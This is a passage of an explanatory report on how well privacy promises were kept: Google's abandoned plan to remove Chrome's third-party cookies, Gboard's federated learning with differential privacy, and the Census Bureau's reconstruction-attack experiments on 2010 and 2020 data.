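| April 2024 | Begin removal in early 2025, if the CMA agreed | Feedback conflicted, and the CMA needed time to review test results |
| July 2024 | Keep them, but ask users to choose | The change would take a lot of work and affect everyone in online advertising |
| April 2025 | Keep them, with no new prompt | Opinions still differed, and technology and regulation had changed |
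| October 2025 | Keep them, and retire most of the replacements | Few companies had adopted the tools |

Google missed its first deadline for removing tracking cookies mainly because the replacement tools were not ready. In January 2020 it promised to begin public trials by the end of the year, starting with sales measurement, and it opened that trial in September. But when *An updated timeline for Privacy Sandbox milestones* (Goel, 2021) announced the first postponement, only four of more than 30 proposals from Chrome and others were in public trials. The post set late 2022 as the goal for deploying the main tools. Their general release began with the July 2023 version of Chrome (*The next stages of Privacy Sandbox*), about seven months after that goal and eighteen months after the original deadline for removing the cookies. Google could have met the original deadline only by removing the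 cookies with little to replace them, which it had said it would not do.

Google's explanations for the delays began to change once the replacement tools existed. In July 2022, Google still said in *Expanding testing for the Privacy Sandbox for the Web* that it was delaying removal to allow enough time for tests. It came closest to removal in January 2024, when it restricted third-party cookies for a random 1 per cent of Chrome users, about 30 million people, according to Silicon UK's *Google Delays Removal Of Third-Party Cookies, Again*. Three months later, Google's *Update on the plan for phase-out of third-party cookies on Chrome* (2024) gave the difficulty of reconciling "divergent feedback" as a reason for waiting. Further tests of the tools' performance could not settle disagreements between companies with opposing interests.

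Chavez (2024) then announced in *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* that Google would no longer remove tracking cookies. He wrote that early tests had shown the replacement tools' potential and that their performance should improve as more companies adopted them. But Google's decision took away the main reason to adopt them. Companies had little reason to rebuild their systems while the old cookies still worked, and each postponement had probably made them doubt that the cookies would ever be removed.

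The later posts are hard to reconcile. In April 2025 Chavez said the cookies would be left alone partly because privacy-enhancing technologies were being adopted faster, and that companies were embracing new tools, including some built on the Privacy Sandbox. Six months later he retired ten of the Sandbox technologies, citing low adoption. One was IP Protection, which would have hidden the network addresses of people using Chrome's private Incognito mode. In April he had planned to launch it by the end of September.

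Even the removal of the tools fell behind schedule. Chrome planned to remove them in version 150, in July 2026. Chromium's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (2025) records that in June 2026, when 1.1 per cent of page loads still used Protected Audience, a Chrome engineer proposed that version 150 begin by removing the related entries from the browser's settings. The release notes for Google's *Chrome 153*, three versions later, list the tool's removal. Few companies probably minded the delay, because Chromium engineers had found that virtually none of the remaining auctions produced a winner.

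### A conflict that engineering could not remove

In autumn 2020 a group now called Movement for an Open Web complained to the CMA that Google was abusing its dominant position, and the CMA opened an investigation in January 2021. Chrome accounted for about half of page views in the UK. The CMA's first concern was that Google's plan would take information away from companies like AdCo, while Google kept what it learned from people who used its own services. It also feared that Google would favour its own advertising business once Chrome ran the auctions, and that Chrome's users would have little say over how companies used their data.

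Some details of the tools worried competitors too. Advertising companies competed partly by defining audiences, such as "new parents" or "keen cooks", in different ways. With Topics, everyone would have to use the same categories, and the CMA expected Google to determine who belonged in them. Google would also set the minimum size of a group in Protected Audience.

If AdCo could no longer follow Maya, she had more privacy, but AdCo had less to offer advertisers than Google did. More detailed reports from the browser would have helped AdCo compete but revealed more about Maya, while more noise would have protected her better but made Google's own records more valuable by comparison. Limits on Google's use of those records could narrow the gap, but someone had to write the limits and check that Google obeyed them.

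Google accepted limits of this kind in February 2022, in legally binding commitments to the CMA. It agreed not to design the tools to favour its own business, not to combine certain kinds of personal data for advertising, and not to give its other divisions information from Chrome that would provide an advantage. It also had to consult other companies, publish test results and pay for an independent monitor. Google would have to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could reopen its investigation if it still had concerns. The CMA intended the commitments to last six years.

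Retail TouchPoints' *Google Again Delays Cookie Deprecation, This Time to 2025* (2024) reports that the CMA raised 39 concerns about the plan in January 2024. When Google decided that July not to remove the cookies, reactions split as they had in the original dispute. Law Society of Ireland's *Google's Chrome shift disappoints regulators* (2024) reports that Britain's data protection regulator was disappointed. The NAI (2024), an American trade body for digital advertising, supported the decision, arguing that removing the cookies without an equivalent replacement would have threatened competition.

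The CMA (2025) released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, the day Google retired the tools. It reasoned that its concerns no longer applied because Google had dropped the plan to remove third-party cookies. All fifteen organisations that responded to its consultation objected, and five warned that Google might change its mind. The CMA replied that Google had told the regulator in writing that it had no plans for material changes. The CMA could fine Google for giving it false information, and could open a new case if Google changed its mind.

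That is a reasonable way to close a competition case, but the outcome had little to do with privacy. The CMA's concerns about competition were resolved because companies could keep tracking people. James Rosewell, co-founder of the group that had complained, called the result "a victory for the Open Web", according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

The CMA was only part of the reason Google kept the cookies. The commitments allowed Google to remove them once it had resolved the CMA's concerns. The CMA also found that publishers still earned much less with the new tools than with cookies, so Google had not met its own condition of satisfying publishers. Five days before Google dropped the user prompt in April 2025, a US federal court ruled that the company had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology. Google did not mention the ruling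 in its announcement, but the ruling made it a bad time for a change that rivals said would hurt them.

### Did fixes that one company could impose arrive sooner?

Google was neither the first nor the only company to try to limit tracking. Some of the other attempts needed many companies to cooperate, while others needed only one:

| Fix | Who had to cooperate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| P3P | Websites, voluntarily | Became a standard in 2002; few sites used it honestly |
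| Do Not Track | Websites and advertising companies, voluntarily | Most ignored it; the standards group closed in 2019 |
| Global Privacy Control | Companies covered by certain state laws | Launched in 2020; California enforces it |
| Safari's full cookie block | Nobody outside Apple | Released in March 2020 |
| Apple's tracking prompt | App developers, as a condition of using Apple's store | Released in April 2021 |

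P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, let websites publish their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 used these policies to decide which third-party cookies to accept. The software worked as designed, but its designers relied on honesty from the companies that had the most to gain from lying. The browser could not check whether a policy was true, and many sites published false or meaningless ones to get their cookies accepted.

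Do Not Track was an even simpler fix, in which the browser added a short signal to each request asking the recipient not to track the user. In February 2012 the main US advertising alliance promised at a White House event to respect such a signal, and expected its members to do so within the year. The promise failed because companies could not agree on what counted as tracking, and because advertisers argued that the signal no longer expressed a user's choice once Microsoft turned it on by default. The alliance left the standards talks in 2013.

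Global Privacy Control sends a very similar signal, but California law requires companies of a certain size to treat it as a request not to sell or share a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general that it had ignored such requests, among other things. Another California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027. The two signals are about equally easy to build, so the difference in results comes almost entirely from the law. Even so, Global Privacy Control does less than its name suggests, because a website can still collect data for its own use.

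Apple could restrict third-party cookies without its competitors' agreement. Safari blocked many of them by default from its launch in 2003, though advertisers, including Google, found ways round the restrictions. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle US government charges that it had misled Safari users about tracking. Apple tightened the rules in 2017 and blocked all third-party cookies by default in March 2020, ten weeks after Google announced its two-year plan. Publishers bore much of the cost. The CMA found that advertising space on Safari and Firefox, which had also restricted the cookies, had become worth much less than equivalent space on Chrome.

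Apple's tracking prompt, which makes apps ask permission before following people across other companies' apps and websites, is a better test of whether fixes arrive on time because Apple gave a target for its release. Apple announced it in June 2020 for that autumn, postponed it to give developers more time, and released it in April 2021, about seven months late. It ran into the same conflict as Google's plan. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it had imposed the prompt, which the authority said placed an excessive burden on other companies. By then the prompt had been in use for almost four years, whereas the CMA intervened before Google had removed any tracking cookies.

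In this small sample, the fixes that one company could impose arrived sooner than those that relied on voluntary agreement. But Apple had an easier task, because it blocked tracking and left advertisers to adapt, whereas Google promised to replace the cookies while keeping publishers and advertisers in business. Apple earned billions of dollars a year from web advertising through Google's payments for searches made in Safari, but search advertising depends far less on third-party cookies. A company that needs no one's help can also keep quiet until its product is ready, as Apple did with Safari's full block. It then has no public deadline to miss, so a count of dated promises will leave out some successes of this kind.

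Google did carry out another change to cookies in Chrome, which it announced in the same January 2020 post that set the two-year target. The post said that from February Chrome would require the cookie labels described earlier. Google put that rule into effect the same year, and website owners around the world had to comply. The rule made cookies more secure but let advertisers keep using them. Google had the technical power to impose both changes, but only the removal of tracking cookies threatened other companies' income.

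### What survived

Of the ten tools that Chrome had made generally available, four were due to remain after the retirement. The most widely used is CHIPS, or partitioned cookies. Chrome normally stores a cookie under the name of the company that set it, but it stores a partitioned cookie under both that name and the site in the address bar (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining CHIPS*). This prevents the company from using the cookie to link a person's visits to different sites, but the company has to request the partitioning. The maker of a customer-service chat window may be willing to do so, while a company that makes its money from tracking has good reason not to.

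FedCM lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. The browser passes on the login without third-party cookies. Private State Tokens let a site that believes a visitor is human issue a signed token, which other sites can check without learning who the visitor is. Fenced Frames, the sealed frames designed for Protected Audience, also remain, although the auctions meant to fill them are being removed.

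The surviving tools mostly do jobs that don't require anyone to give up advertising income. Other browsers have also adopted CHIPS and FedCM, which gives website developers more reason to use them. One company could release a tool quickly, but that did not ensure it would last. Private Aggregation, a tool for producing combined statistics, has been retired. Chromium's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* reports that no other browser maker had shown interest in it.

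None of the four achieves Google's announced 2020 aim of making third-party cookies obsolete, so the promise counts as broken rather than "reduced". Google now supports Attribution, a shared standard for measuring advertising that it is developing with other browser makers. AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics* notes that the proposal did not originate at Google. This time, Google's announcement gave no completion date.

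## What federated learning promised and when it arrived

Other companies resisted Google's plan to remove tracking cookies because it threatened their income. No other company stood to lose much when Google changed how it trains Gboard, its keyboard app for Android phones. Google writes the app, runs the servers and decides when a new model is ready. It has used federated learning to improve Gboard's suggestions since 2017 and has strengthened the privacy protection several times. This record looks better than that of the census or the Privacy Sandbox. But Google set few deadlines, and by 2026 it was training some models in a way that abandons federated learning's original selling point, that people's typing would stay on their phones.

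### One training round

A keyboard that suggests the next word has to learn from what people type. People write messages differently from web pages, so public text is a poor substitute, but messages contain passwords and private conversations. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed leaving the text on people's phones and sending the model there to be trained.

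In each round, the server sends the current model to a group of phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing and returns the result. The server averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more examples, and sends the improved model to another group. Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Suppose one number in the model controls how readily it suggests "morning" after "good", and the number is now 0.20. Maya's phone has 30 examples and raises it to 0.40. Ben's phone has 10 examples and lowers it to 0.12. The server calculates the new value as

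(30 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.12) ÷ 40 = 0.33

A real keyboard model has millions of adjustable numbers, and thousands of phones take part in each round of training. Phones upload slowly, so McMahan and colleagues had each phone do more training before uploading its results. This reduced the number of rounds needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

### Why keeping data on the phone is not enough

Maya's messages never left her phone, but the server received 0.40, which reflects what she typed. If Ben knew the average and the number of examples, he could also work out her number by subtracting his own share: (40 × 0.33 − 10 × 0.12) ÷ 30 = 0.40. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that users still had to trust the server to some extent, and described a simple kind of model whose updates would reveal exactly which words someone had entered. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, later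 recovered typed words from updates to Gboard's next-word model.

The finished model can also reveal private information. If Maya often types "my locker code is 4417", the keyboard may learn to suggest 4417 to a stranger who types the first four words. Training on phones does nothing to stop this. McMahan and Thakurta (2022) write in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* that federated learning by itself "does not directly tackle this problem".

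Google added a separate protection for each weakness. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simplified version, the phones first multiply their changes by their numbers of examples, which gives +6.0 for Maya and −0.8 for Ben. They then agree on a secret random number, say 50, which Maya's phone adds and Ben's subtracts. The server receives 56.0 and −50.8. It can learn little from either number alone, but adding them gives the correct total of 5.2. Dividing that by 40 gives 0.13, the amount the model should change. Ben could still work out Maya's number by subtracting his own from the total, so Google's protocol reveals a total only when hundreds or thousands of phones have contributed.

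Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal. Each phone first shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.10, Maya's change falls from +0.20 to +0.10, while Ben's −0.08 stays the same. Gboard's version gives every phone equal weight, so the average change becomes +0.01. No phone can alter the sum by more than 0.10, and the server uses this limit to decide how much noise to add. That noise would swamp the result from two phones but has much less effect on an average across 6,500.

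The standard method also requires the server to choose phones at random, which Google could not guarantee because phones connect when it suits their owners. So its engineers adopted an algorithm that adds noise in one round and subtracts some of the same noise later, so the errors partly cancel. This algorithm works without random selection but requires a limit on how often each phone takes part.

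### The protections reach Gboard

McMahan and Ramage announced the method in *Federated Learning* in April 2017, when Google was already testing it on Gboard's search suggestions. They wrote that it allowed smarter models "all while ensuring privacy". *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reported that the system was ready for production use on tens of millions of devices. The system still had no formal limit on what a model could reveal about a user.

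Google first used noise in Gboard's training in 2020. Tests ruled out some kinds of memorisation, but Google could not calculate a meaningful privacy guarantee. It announced the first model with such a guarantee in February 2022, almost five years after the original announcement. The model suggested words to people typing in Spanish, had about 1.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and took six days to train. McMahan and Thakurta believed it was the first neural network in everyday use to be trained directly on user data with a formal privacy guarantee, and said the approach was still far from possible for most products.

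Differential privacy spread quickly within Gboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that all the keyboard's neural next-word models had a privacy guarantee and that Google would require one for every future language model in Gboard. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) counted more than 30 such models by February 2024, in at least seven languages and 15 countries.

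The noise added for privacy did little harm to the suggestions. In Germany, the new model was about 12 per cent more accurate than the simpler statistical model it replaced. The United States is a fairer test, because Google already had a neural model there that was trained without noise. People chose the new model's suggestions 0.4 per cent less often than the old one's, but its accuracy was 0.1 per cent higher.

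### What an epsilon of 0.994 or 13.69 means

The ε of these models ranges from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ at one in ten billion. Suppose someone examining a finished model starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Maya's phone helped train it. Leaving δ aside, if ε is 0.994, nothing in the model can justify raising that estimate above about 73 per cent. If ε is 13.69, the ceiling is 99.9999 per cent, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing.

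Xu and Zhang call the privacy guarantee strong at an ε of 1 and reasonable at an ε of 10, but Gboard's range extends above 10. They point out that these are worst-case limits, and that research with simulated attacks suggests such models may leak less than the limits allow.

Both ends of the range are Portuguese models:

| | Brazil | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.994 | 13.69 |
| Estimated number of phones | 16.6 million | 830,000 |
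| Phones per round | More than 12,000 | 6,500 |
| Rounds | 2,000 | 530 |
| Most rounds any phone joined | 2 | 8 |

The Portuguese model needed about 3.4 million contributions from 830,000 phones, an average of four per phone. Each extra contribution from a phone weakens its owner's protection. Brazil had enough phones that training could use more of them in each round and still use each one less often. Gboard can therefore offer its strongest guarantees only where it has many users.

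Each guarantee covers one phone in one training run. If Maya's phone helps to train both a next-word model and a model that ranks corrections, the privacy losses add up, and they grow whenever Google retrains either model. The published figures also leave out the trial runs engineers use to adjust the settings. McMahan and Thakurta noted that the first Spanish model had a stronger guarantee than the 2020 census. That comparison makes Gboard look slightly better than it is, because the Census Bureau publishes a census once a decade, while Google may train several models on the same phones within a few years.

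### Few promises had dates

Google usually announced a protection once it was working, or promised it without a date:

| Protection in Gboard | When Google said it would arrive | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | "In the near future" (April 2017) | First language model with it and differential privacy in June 2023 |
| Formal differential privacy guarantee | No public date | First model announced in February 2022 |
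| The same guarantee for all older federated language models | "In 2023" (June 2023) | Complete by July 2025 |
| Secure aggregation with differential privacy in more models | "In 2023" (June 2023) | Two models by February 2024 |
| Model training on protected server hardware | "Soon" (March 2025) | Reported in September 2026 |

Both dated promises come from *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper. The first was to replace every federated language model that lacked a formal guarantee. Xu and Zhang reported in February 2024 that Google had done this for the neural next-word models, and in July 2025, in *Synthetic and federated*, that it had replaced all the others. Google may have finished on time or up to nineteen months late.

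Google described the second promise only as an aim and did not say how many models it meant. By February 2024 it had added secure aggregation to a Spanish model as well as the US English model it had launched in June 2023, and one extra model just about satisfies the wording. Secure aggregation made training notably slower, and *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains that the method's use remained limited because phones had to stay online through several exchanges with the server.

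A count of dated promises would therefore include one with an uncertain completion date and another too vague to fail badly, but it would leave out the 2022 guarantee, which matters more than either. Google made both dated promises only six months before the deadline, when it had already trained more than twenty models with differential privacy.

Adding the undated successes would bias the count in the other direction, because people rarely notice when an undated hope goes unfulfilled. In 2017 McMahan and Ramage also hoped to use federated learning to rank people's photos. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's uses of the method, including emoji suggestions, message replies and voice detection, but not photo ranking.

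### Google's engineers revise the definition

In 2019 researchers at a Google workshop defined federated learning as a method in which each participant's raw data "is stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". In 2024 Daly and colleagues proposed dropping that requirement. Under their definition, a complete system gives each phone control over its data, over which computations may use that data, and over how well the results protect anonymity. The data may be stored on the phone or in the cloud.

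They had practical reasons for the change. Training on phones was "often possible but seldom easy", since phones differ in speed and may disconnect halfway through a round. The systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters. Users also could not check that Google's server added the noise it was supposed to. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that basic systems gave limited protection against a malicious operator.

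Their remedy relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Google first used them in Gboard to discover new words, as *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes. If the server looked at individual contributions, the previous method guaranteed no better than an ε of 10 per phone per day. The new method guarantees about 1.1 per phone per week, and outsiders can check the software. The new method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

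*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to training. Maya's phone now encrypts the training examples themselves and uploads them with a policy that names the only program allowed to use them. A key service, which also runs on protected hardware, checks the program before releasing the key. Google publishes the policy and program in a public log, where outsiders can check that the program adds the noise. The keys are meant to expire after a set time.

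In a test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model trained with the new system used a third of the previous privacy budget, with no significant effect on typing speed or on how often people changed words. Training took three weeks instead of two months. A Japanese model learned from 17.8 million phones, compared with 8.5 million under the old system, which had favoured phones that were often available.

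Whether Maya is safer depends on what she is worried about. The new system protects her better if Google or one of its employees wants to read her messages, because she no longer has to take the company's word for what the server does. But she could be worse off if someone finds a flaw in the processor, because the server now holds an encrypted copy of her examples instead of only a summary of what the model learned from them. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding such flaws. Their own system adds secure aggregation as a second layer of defence, but it calculates statistics and does not train models.

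In 2017 Google promised to protect privacy and to keep all training data on the phone. It now protects privacy better in most respects, but it no longer keeps the second promise for models trained on the new system, even if federated learning is redefined.

### Large language models

Federated learning has not kept up with the growth of language models. Gboard's first model with a formal guarantee had 1.3 million parameters, and the largest that Google had trained on the new system by September 2026 had 10 million. Large language models have billions. In 2024, Daly and colleagues considered models of that size too large to train on phones, even with methods that adjust only a small part of the model. Moving the work to servers removes the phone's limits, but Daly and colleagues wrote in 2026 that much larger models may need protected graphics processors and faster connections between machines.

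Google uses federated learning indirectly to train the large model behind Gboard's proofreading tool. According to Xu and Zhang (2025), another large model generates typical phone conversations and adds mistakes to them. Small models, which Google has trained on real typing with federated learning and differential privacy, then help identify the most realistic examples. Google trains the proofreader on these examples instead of anyone's messages. The method is useful, but the proofreader learns from users only through what the small models have learned.

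### How far the success extends

Apple has also used federated learning, for speech recognition in Siri and for its own keyboard. Meta has built a system, and groups of hospitals and banks have tried it on medical records and fraud detection. But the detailed record of dates and guarantees comes from Google, whose employees wrote nearly all of it. Until 2025, outsiders could read much of the code but could not confirm what Google's servers were running.

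Keyboard suggestions are also an unusually easy case. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word a person types is the correct answer. A small model is good enough, a bad suggestion delays the user only briefly, and Gboard has so many users that the noise can largely average out. A hospital that wants to detect a rare disease has none of these advantages.

Google also controlled the app and the server, so it could change them together without asking anyone else to adopt a standard. That control can't fully explain the result, because Google controlled Chrome too and still failed to remove tracking cookies. The incentives were different for federated learning, which gave Google a better keyboard and let it learn from messages it would have struggled to justify collecting. Engineers could reconcile privacy with accuracy by using more phones and better algorithms, and no one had to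 give up a source of income.

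## Experiments and field measurements of the delivered systems

Google could test a new Gboard model by checking how often people accepted its suggestions. Testing whether their messages became safer is harder, because people rarely learn that someone has inferred a fact about them from a model or a table. Researchers have therefore attacked the released systems to see what leaks, and have measured the protections' drawbacks and how many organisations use them. The fullest evidence concerns the census, because the Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 data and then repeated the attack on the same answers after protecting them with the 2020 system.

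### Rebuilding the 2010 census records

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) explains the attack using a one-resident block in Yankton, South Dakota. One published table listed the resident as white, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. Anyone could combine these tables into a full description that no single table contained.

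Reconstructing individual records for larger blocks requires software that searches for a set of records consistent with every published table. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one set of 16 records fits its tables. That set includes a white man aged 67 to 69, the only man in that age group on the block. Anyone with a list of names, addresses and ages could therefore identify him and learn his race.

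The team rebuilt the records for the whole country from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the tables, and an outsider could establish this without seeing any confidential data. The rebuilt records gave most adults' ages only to within a few years, and they reflected the swapping that the bureau had done before publication. Even so, they matched people's real answers on sex, age group, race and ethnicity for 92 per cent of the population, or 47 per cent when exact age was used instead of age group.

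The records had no names, so the team took names from lists of names, addresses and birth dates that the bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. It looked for a listed person with the same block, sex and age as a rebuilt record, then assigned that record's race and ethnicity to the name. It made 166 million links, of which 68 million, or 41 per cent, were correct in every respect. Many of the errors came from the commercial lists, since only 37 per cent of their entries agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. When the team simulated an attacker who had accurate details from the census itself, 78 per cent of 268 million links were correct.

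### Guessing from the neighbours

The bureau had released earlier versions of these figures, and critics asked how many of the matches were due to luck. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) examined a version in which 46 per cent of the rebuilt records matched a real person's block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes were drawn at random from national figures. They then drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex in the same way, and 52.6 per cent of these matched someone in the simulated blocks. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on a person's block would be right 77.8 per cent of the time, so luck alone should produce matches in about 0.526 × 0.778 = 41 per cent of cases.

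That is close to the bureau's 46 per cent, but the two figures count matches differently. Suppose a block has one woman aged 34, and someone guesses "woman, 34" ten times. Ruggles and Van Riper would count ten matches, because each guess fits somebody on the block. The bureau would count one, because it removed each person from the pool after a match. Abowd and colleagues argue that the looser rule makes guessing look more successful than it is. On blocks with fewer than ten people, the simulation got age and sex right only 2.6 per cent of the time, while the bureau matched all the characteristics for just over 20 per cent of people.

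*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) avoided the problem of simulated people by using real census tables. Francis guessed that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. This required only people's addresses, and for 98 per cent of people it was right 75 per cent of the time on average. The bureau's attack also required age and sex, and had the same accuracy for 85 per cent of people. Francis used 2010 data that the bureau had protected with its new system, differential privacy, which did nothing to stop his guesses. He argued that the bureau had been wrong to treat this kind of inference as a breach, since a census is supposed to reveal what neighbourhoods are like, and he did not conclude that the new system had failed.

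The bureau's later results support him on the national figures. Guesses based on the majority were right for 46 per cent of the links to the commercial lists, compared with 41 per cent for the attack. With accurate names and ages, guessing was right for 77 per cent and the attack for 78 per cent. The bureau had said that an attacker with that information could re-identify 179 million people, or 58 per cent of the population. That number is a poor measure of the privacy risk if an attacker could do nearly as well by looking up what the neighbourhood is like.

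Abowd and colleagues reply that the national average hides the people most at risk. They describe a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident. Someone who guesses "white" for everyone is right for 90 per cent of the residents but wrong for the Asian resident. An attacker who rebuilds the records can also get that person's race right, and only because that person answered the census. Differential privacy applies the same test, which is whether the inference depends on the person's own data. In the case of Rick the smoker it does not, because his insurer would have learned about the risks of smoking without his data.

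The team therefore looked separately at 3.4 million people who were outside the largest racial and ethnic group on their block and were the only person there of their sex and age group. They all lived on blocks where only one set of records was possible. For an attacker with accurate names and ages, the results were:

| Source of the inference | People linked to a record | Race and ethnicity correct | Share correct |
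|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 tables as published | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95% |
| Guessing the block's largest group | 2,418,000 | 61,000 | 3% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 2,418,000 | 488,000 | 20% |
| Tables after swapping 5% of households | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97% |
| Tables after swapping 50% of households | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 78% |
| Tables from the 2020 system | 671,000 | 147,000 | 22% |

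Guessing the largest group fails here because the team chose people who did not belong to it. The 95 per cent is more informative, because it means that the published tables exposed these people about as much as releasing the underlying records would have, and the bureau considered such a release illegal. But these people make up only about 1 per cent of the population, and a real attacker in 2010 would have had worse information. With the commercial lists, the attack correctly identified the race and ethnicity of 560,000 people in this group, or about one US resident in 550.

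*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) raised a different objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and each attaches different identities to the records. Many reconstructions do exist, but Abowd and colleagues calculated how much they could differ. When they used age groups instead of exact ages, no more than about 20 per cent of the country's reconstructed records could differ in even one characteristic from the file the bureau used to make its tables, and none could for the 97 million people on blocks where the tables allowed only one reconstruction. An attacker would still not know whether swapping had changed a particular record. Because of swapping, the attack could link only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million vulnerable people to a record, but 95 per cent of those links gave the right race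 and ethnicity.

The remaining dispute is about how much the exposure matters. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that a person's age and race are often available in voter registration records and other public sources, and consider it implausible that an attacker would go to so much trouble to get them. Abowd and colleagues answer that other census tables could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. Those disclosures would be much more serious, but Abowd and colleagues did not test for them. They all worked for the bureau or its contractors, although they have published the code and enough public data for others to repeat the reconstruction.

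### The same attack on the 2020 system

The bureau's attack did much worse on data from the new system, although Francis suspected in 2022 that it would work about as well. Abowd and colleagues tried it using the 2010 answers and the final settings for the main demographic file. As the last row of the table shows, the attacker could link far fewer of the vulnerable people to a record, and was right about only 22 per cent of those, roughly the same as guessing in proportion to the block's population. The number of correct inferences fell by 94 per cent.

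The alternatives did worse. Swapping 5 per cent of households kept the tables about as accurate as the bureau's published 2010 tables, but gave these people almost no protection. Swapping half of all households made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did, and the attacker was still right more than three-quarters of the time.

The team also tried withholding tables under rules adapted from the 1980 census, which would have removed up to 88 per cent of the block-level tables that states need to draw districts. This finding is relevant to the Commerce Department's 2026 ban on noise, but the team did not test the coarser categories that the department prefers, so we can't use the results to estimate how much detail the 2030 census will lose.

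An attack of this kind sets a minimum for the risk, because someone with more tables or a better method could learn more. For the same reason, the failure of one attack on the 2020 system does not prove that every attack would fail. The formal guarantee of differential privacy covers every attack, but it is very loose at the ε of 17.14 that the bureau chose for the redistricting file on people. The case that the system protected people therefore rests mainly on this experiment, which the bureau ran on its own system.

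### Errors in the published counts

The bureau also promised that the statistics would remain usable. Francis compared the size of the largest racial and ethnic group on each block before and after the bureau applied the new system. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.8 people on the smallest blocks and 4.0 on the largest. He found substantial distortion on blocks with nine people or fewer, but not on larger ones. These measurements are approximate because he counted only adults and his "before" figures already contained changes from swapping.

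Other researchers were more worried. IPUMS, a data project at the University of Minnesota where Ruggles works, summarised early studies by several groups, including teams at Harvard and the City University of New York. It concluded that the system was likely to harm redistricting and many kinds of research. But these groups had tested trial versions, so their studies are weaker evidence about the system the bureau finally used. The April 2021 version used an ε of 12.2, while the bureau later chose 17.14 for the file on people alone, which meant less noise.

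One of the studies IPUMS lists, by Kenny and colleagues, also tested whether the noise prevented people from predicting an individual's race from a name and address. According to Francis, the noise did not make those predictions worse. Abowd and colleagues object that Kenny's team, like the other critics, mistook what anyone could infer about a neighbourhood for a leak of a person's answers.

Abowd and colleagues cite two studies that reached more favourable conclusions. Wright and Irimata, in work published through the bureau, found the 2020 redistricting data suitable for drawing districts and checking them under the Voting Rights Act. Christ, Radway and Bellovin found that differential privacy could be about as useful as swapping for redistricting while protecting privacy better. They also found that swapping places a disproportionate privacy burden on minority groups.

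On this evidence, the redistricting data and the main demographic file performed as the bureau said they would, except that their figures for individual small blocks are unreliable. The experiment did not cover the detailed files on ethnic and tribal groups or the supplemental file on households. Those files are harder to protect because they describe smaller groups or combine facts about several people, so success with the main file is weak evidence that they work as promised.

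### Attacks on Google's replacements for cookies

Google's tools had to stop companies from following people across sites while still letting them sell advertising, and Topics shows how hard that is. Suppose AdCo has code on both the news site and the boot shop, and the browser no longer sends it a cookie that connects Maya's visits. Each week AdCo can still ask the browser for one of her interests on each site. If her five main interests stay the same, AdCo will eventually collect all five on both sites. The browser sometimes reports a random interest instead, but the same random interest is unlikely to come up twice, so AdCo can ignore any that appear only once.

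There are more than 42 billion ways to choose five interests from a list of 350. Many people share popular combinations such as sport, films and cooking, but someone with unusual tastes may be the only visitor with their set. If AdCo finds that set on both sites, it can conclude that the two visitors are probably the same person. Grib and colleagues cite five studies of such attacks. The risk grows the longer a company watches and shrinks if a person's interests change.

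Researchers found weaknesses in other tools. Several studies showed that companies could use side effects of Protected Audience, which ran advertising auctions in the browser, to leak information about users or build a lasting identifier. Another study showed that Shared Storage, which let companies keep data in the browser for use across sites, could carry information from one site to another despite its restrictions.

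The measurement tools did better. Grib and colleagues cite a proof by Ghazi and others that reports from Attribution Reporting and Private Aggregation satisfy differential privacy, even when a company chooses its next question after seeing earlier answers. Attribution Reporting could send a noisy report about a single click, but a shop can learn what it needs from totals across many clicks, where noise matters less. Choosing an advertisement for Maya requires information about Maya, so the designers of Topics and Protected Audience could hide less about her.

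### What the trials of publishers' income measured

The replacements for cookies also had to keep websites in business. In Google's trial, the publishers that lost about 70 per cent of their income per page view were competing with publishers that still had cookies, so the figure doesn't reliably predict what would happen if every publisher lost them.

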